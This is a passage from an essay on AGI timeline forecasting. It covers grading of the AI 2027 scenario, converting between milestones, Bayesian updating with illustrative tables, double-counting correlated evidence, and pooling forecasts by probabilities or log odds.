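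thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ten days after the revision, Kinniment and colleagues published the METR results in which models designed no useful new tests of AI. Those results are a reason to doubt the extrapolation of research taste, because designing a good test takes exactly that skill.

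### Grading the scenario, and criticisms of the model

Between revisions, the team also compares *AI 2027* with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided actual progress by predicted progress for each quantity the scenario predicted. They concluded in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this further, before any help from AI.

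The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July the overall estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Critics objected to what went into the average. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that uplift stood at only 17% of its predicted level and that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Uplift is the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, so this was a good objection in February. By November the team was arguing that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments rest on rough estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and the team has since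 lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

The original model had simpler faults. After an outside critic examined it, the team admitted that a graph it had circulated didn't show a typical run, withdrew one argument for accelerating growth and paid the critic $500. The 2025 forecast also gave an "all-things-considered" date without explaining how the team had adjusted the model's output. The team now gives reasons for its adjustments. In August, for example, Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

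Naam's objection that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research also applies to this model. The team's newer methods partly address the objection by considering uplift and revenue, which reflect how AI is used in practice. But employees' estimates of their own speed-up are a weak substitute for measured results.

Work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that both sides may be right about different tasks. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved toward later dates because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later moved back toward earlier dates. It estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, up from an earlier expectation of about 4 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, it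 estimates that horizons are only a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. An AGI forecast that used only one of these comparisons would move earlier with the first and later with the second.

### Scott Alexander's dates

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave his own forecast in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

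Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for most such work but is held back by confusion, poor awareness of its situation and an inability to act alone for long. METR's graph suggests to him that the last of these will reach human level near the early end of his range, and the others seem to be improving about as fast. AI that speeds up its own development could bring the date forward. He calls this one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows what happens to progress when research talent far exceeds computing power. His reasons for later dates include a shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI can't learn continuously on the job. He allows for dates after 2045 mainly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

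Alexander's forecast is much less precise than Kokotajlo's and less independent than it looks. He writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and he sides with Lifland over Kokotajlo partly because he couldn't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that scarce computing power won't slow the development of better algorithms. Averaging Lifland's date with Alexander's therefore gives Lifland extra weight.

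### Translating between milestones

A forecaster has to convert forecasts to the same event before combining them. Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder was November 2027, and his November median for a superhuman AI researcher was also in 2027. His date for the researcher had moved from the end of 2028, but someone who thought both medians referred to the same milestone would conclude that he had hardly changed his mind.

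If milestone B follows milestone A after a gap, the conversion is

P(B by year t) = sum over years s of P(A arrives in year s) × P(gap ≤ t − s)

Alexander provides enough numbers to try this. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. Drawing straight lines between his stated points, he gives about a 57% chance of AGI by the end of 2037. The chance that AI is doing half of knowledge work by then comes from three groups of cases:

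| When AGI arrives | Chance | Average chance that the gap has passed by the end of 2037 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 2035 to 2037 | 7% | 12.5% | 0.9% |

The total is 23%, less than half of his 57% for AGI itself.

This calculation assumes that the gap is equally long whenever AGI arrives. Alexander's reasoning casts doubt on that, because an AI that improves itself quickly would arrive early and could also organise its own adoption. The 23% may therefore be slightly low. A better conversion would need forecasts of the gap itself. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight specialists and ten superforecasters how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

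### A worked update

The next example uses illustrative numbers to update a whole forecast of when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work. The forecaster starts with a 15% chance that this happens by 2030, 25% for 2031 to 2040, 30% for 2041 to 2060 and 30% for later or never.

The first observation is a faster capability trend, such as time horizons doubling every four months or so instead of every six or seven. With the forecaster's guesses for its likelihood, Bayes' rule gives:

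| Arrival | Prior | Likelihood of the trend | Product | Updated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 15% | 0.6 | 9.0% | 28% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 0.4 | 10.0% | 31% |
| 2041–2060 | 30% | 0.25 | 7.5% | 23% |
| Later or never | 30% | 0.2 | 6.0% | 18% |

If probability is spread evenly within each period, the median moves from 2047 to early 2038.

The second observation is an earlier median in a survey of AI researchers. The forecaster thinks this had a 0.5 chance of happening if AI arrives by 2030 or in the 2030s, 0.4 if it arrives between 2041 and 2060, and 0.3 otherwise. These figures are closer together than those for the trend because researchers might become more optimistic whether or not AI is near.

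| Arrival | After the trend | Survey as independent evidence | Survey at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| 2031–2040 | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| 2041–2060 | 23% | 21% | 22% |
| Later or never | 18% | 13% | 15% |

The middle column multiplies by the survey's likelihoods as they stand. That would be correct if the researchers' answers had nothing to do with the trend except through the true arrival date. In fact they had watched much of the same progress. The last column therefore raises each survey likelihood to a power w before multiplying:

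updated probability ∝ prior × L(trend) × L(survey)^w

The survey counts in full at w = 1 and not at all at w = 0. At w = 0.5 the likelihoods become 0.71, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.55, so the survey favours arrival by 2030 over "later or never" by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.7. Setting w to one half is a judgment call. The 2024 survey's respondents answered before the most recent rise in time horizons but had used many of the earlier models on METR's graph, so their evidence only partly overlaps with the trend.

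Even at full weight, the survey moves the median by less than two years, from early 2038 to spring 2036. The result depends more on one guessed likelihood in the first table, that of the faster trend given arrival by 2030. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. If both groups would have expected the faster trend, this likelihood should be 0.4, the same as for arrival in the 2030s. The chance of arrival by 2030 after updating on the trend is then 20% instead of 28%. Raising the likelihood to 0.8 gives 34%. The chance therefore varies by 14 points depending on this likelihood, compared with about three points depending on how the survey is weighted.

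### Counting the same evidence twice

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier AGI dates is more convincing because surveys, markets and models of computing power, which they call independent methods, all moved. The methods work differently, but the people who use them read the same papers and try the same AI models. They also defer to one another. Kokotajlo read the Anthropic surveys as implying that uplift doubles about every 3.5 months, but he used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Alexander also defers to Lifland.

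Four sources that each favour early arrival by a factor of 1.5 illustrate the cost of ignoring this. Treated as independent, they give a combined ratio of 1.5⁴ = 5.1 and raise a 20% forecast to 56%. If every pair of sources has errors with correlation ρ, then n sources are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.7, four sources are worth 1.3. The combined ratio falls to 1.7, and the forecast rises to only 30%. Nobody has measured ρ for timeline forecasts, but the common reaction to ChatGPT in 2023 suggests that it is high.

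METR's November report also prompted new statements from the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano, which thezvi covers. A reader who updates on the report and then on each of these statements counts METR's evidence four times. The report also overlapped with older evidence. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up with its Claude Opus 5.5 model, so thezvi thinks those who made large revisions in November should have made many of them earlier.

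A forecaster can avoid much of this by listing observations instead of opinions. For each new source, the forecaster then estimates the likelihood of its answer, given the arrival date and everything already on the list. Metaculus's median for general AI had moved from 2033 to 2030 by 26 October, ten days before METR's report, so the shift can't be a reaction to the report, but it could be a reaction to the summer's model releases, which are also on Epoch's index. Christiano's new forecast would justify a separate update only to the extent that it reflects knowledge or reasoning beyond the documents everyone else read.

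### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Sometimes a forecaster has several people's probabilities but can't reconstruct their evidence, and has to average. The simplest method takes the mean of the probabilities. Another takes the mean of the log odds:

pooled log odds = (1/n) × sum of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds give nearly the same result when the forecasts are similar, and differ most when one forecast is close to zero. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The mean of the probabilities is 5%, but the mean of the log odds gives 3%, because the odds at 9% are about ten times the odds at 1%.

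Averaging log odds also handles new evidence more consistently. If both groups see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the pooled forecast becomes 11% whether one updates each group first or pools them first. With mean probabilities, the answer is 16% in one order and 17% in the other. But with log odds, a single forecaster who answers 0% forces the pooled probability to 0%, however confident everyone else is. Pooling several periods separately by log odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, so they need rescaling.

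Whether to average probabilities or log odds depends on why people disagree. If one group understands AI correctly and the other doesn't, and nobody knows which, the chance is halfway between 9% and 1%, so the mean of the probabilities is right. The AI Futures Project combines its three August methods with a weighted average of this kind. If both groups have much the same understanding but turn it into numbers with random error, averaging log odds is better, because someone unsure whether a small chance is 1% or 4% is likely to be off by some factor rather than by a fixed number of percentage points.

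Both averages are wrong when forecasters hold separate evidence. For example, if two forecasters start at 20% and each finds a different observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, each moves to 33%, so both averages are also 33%. But someone who knew both observations would multiply the original odds by 4 and reach 50%. If the two had instead read the same METR report, 33% would be correct.
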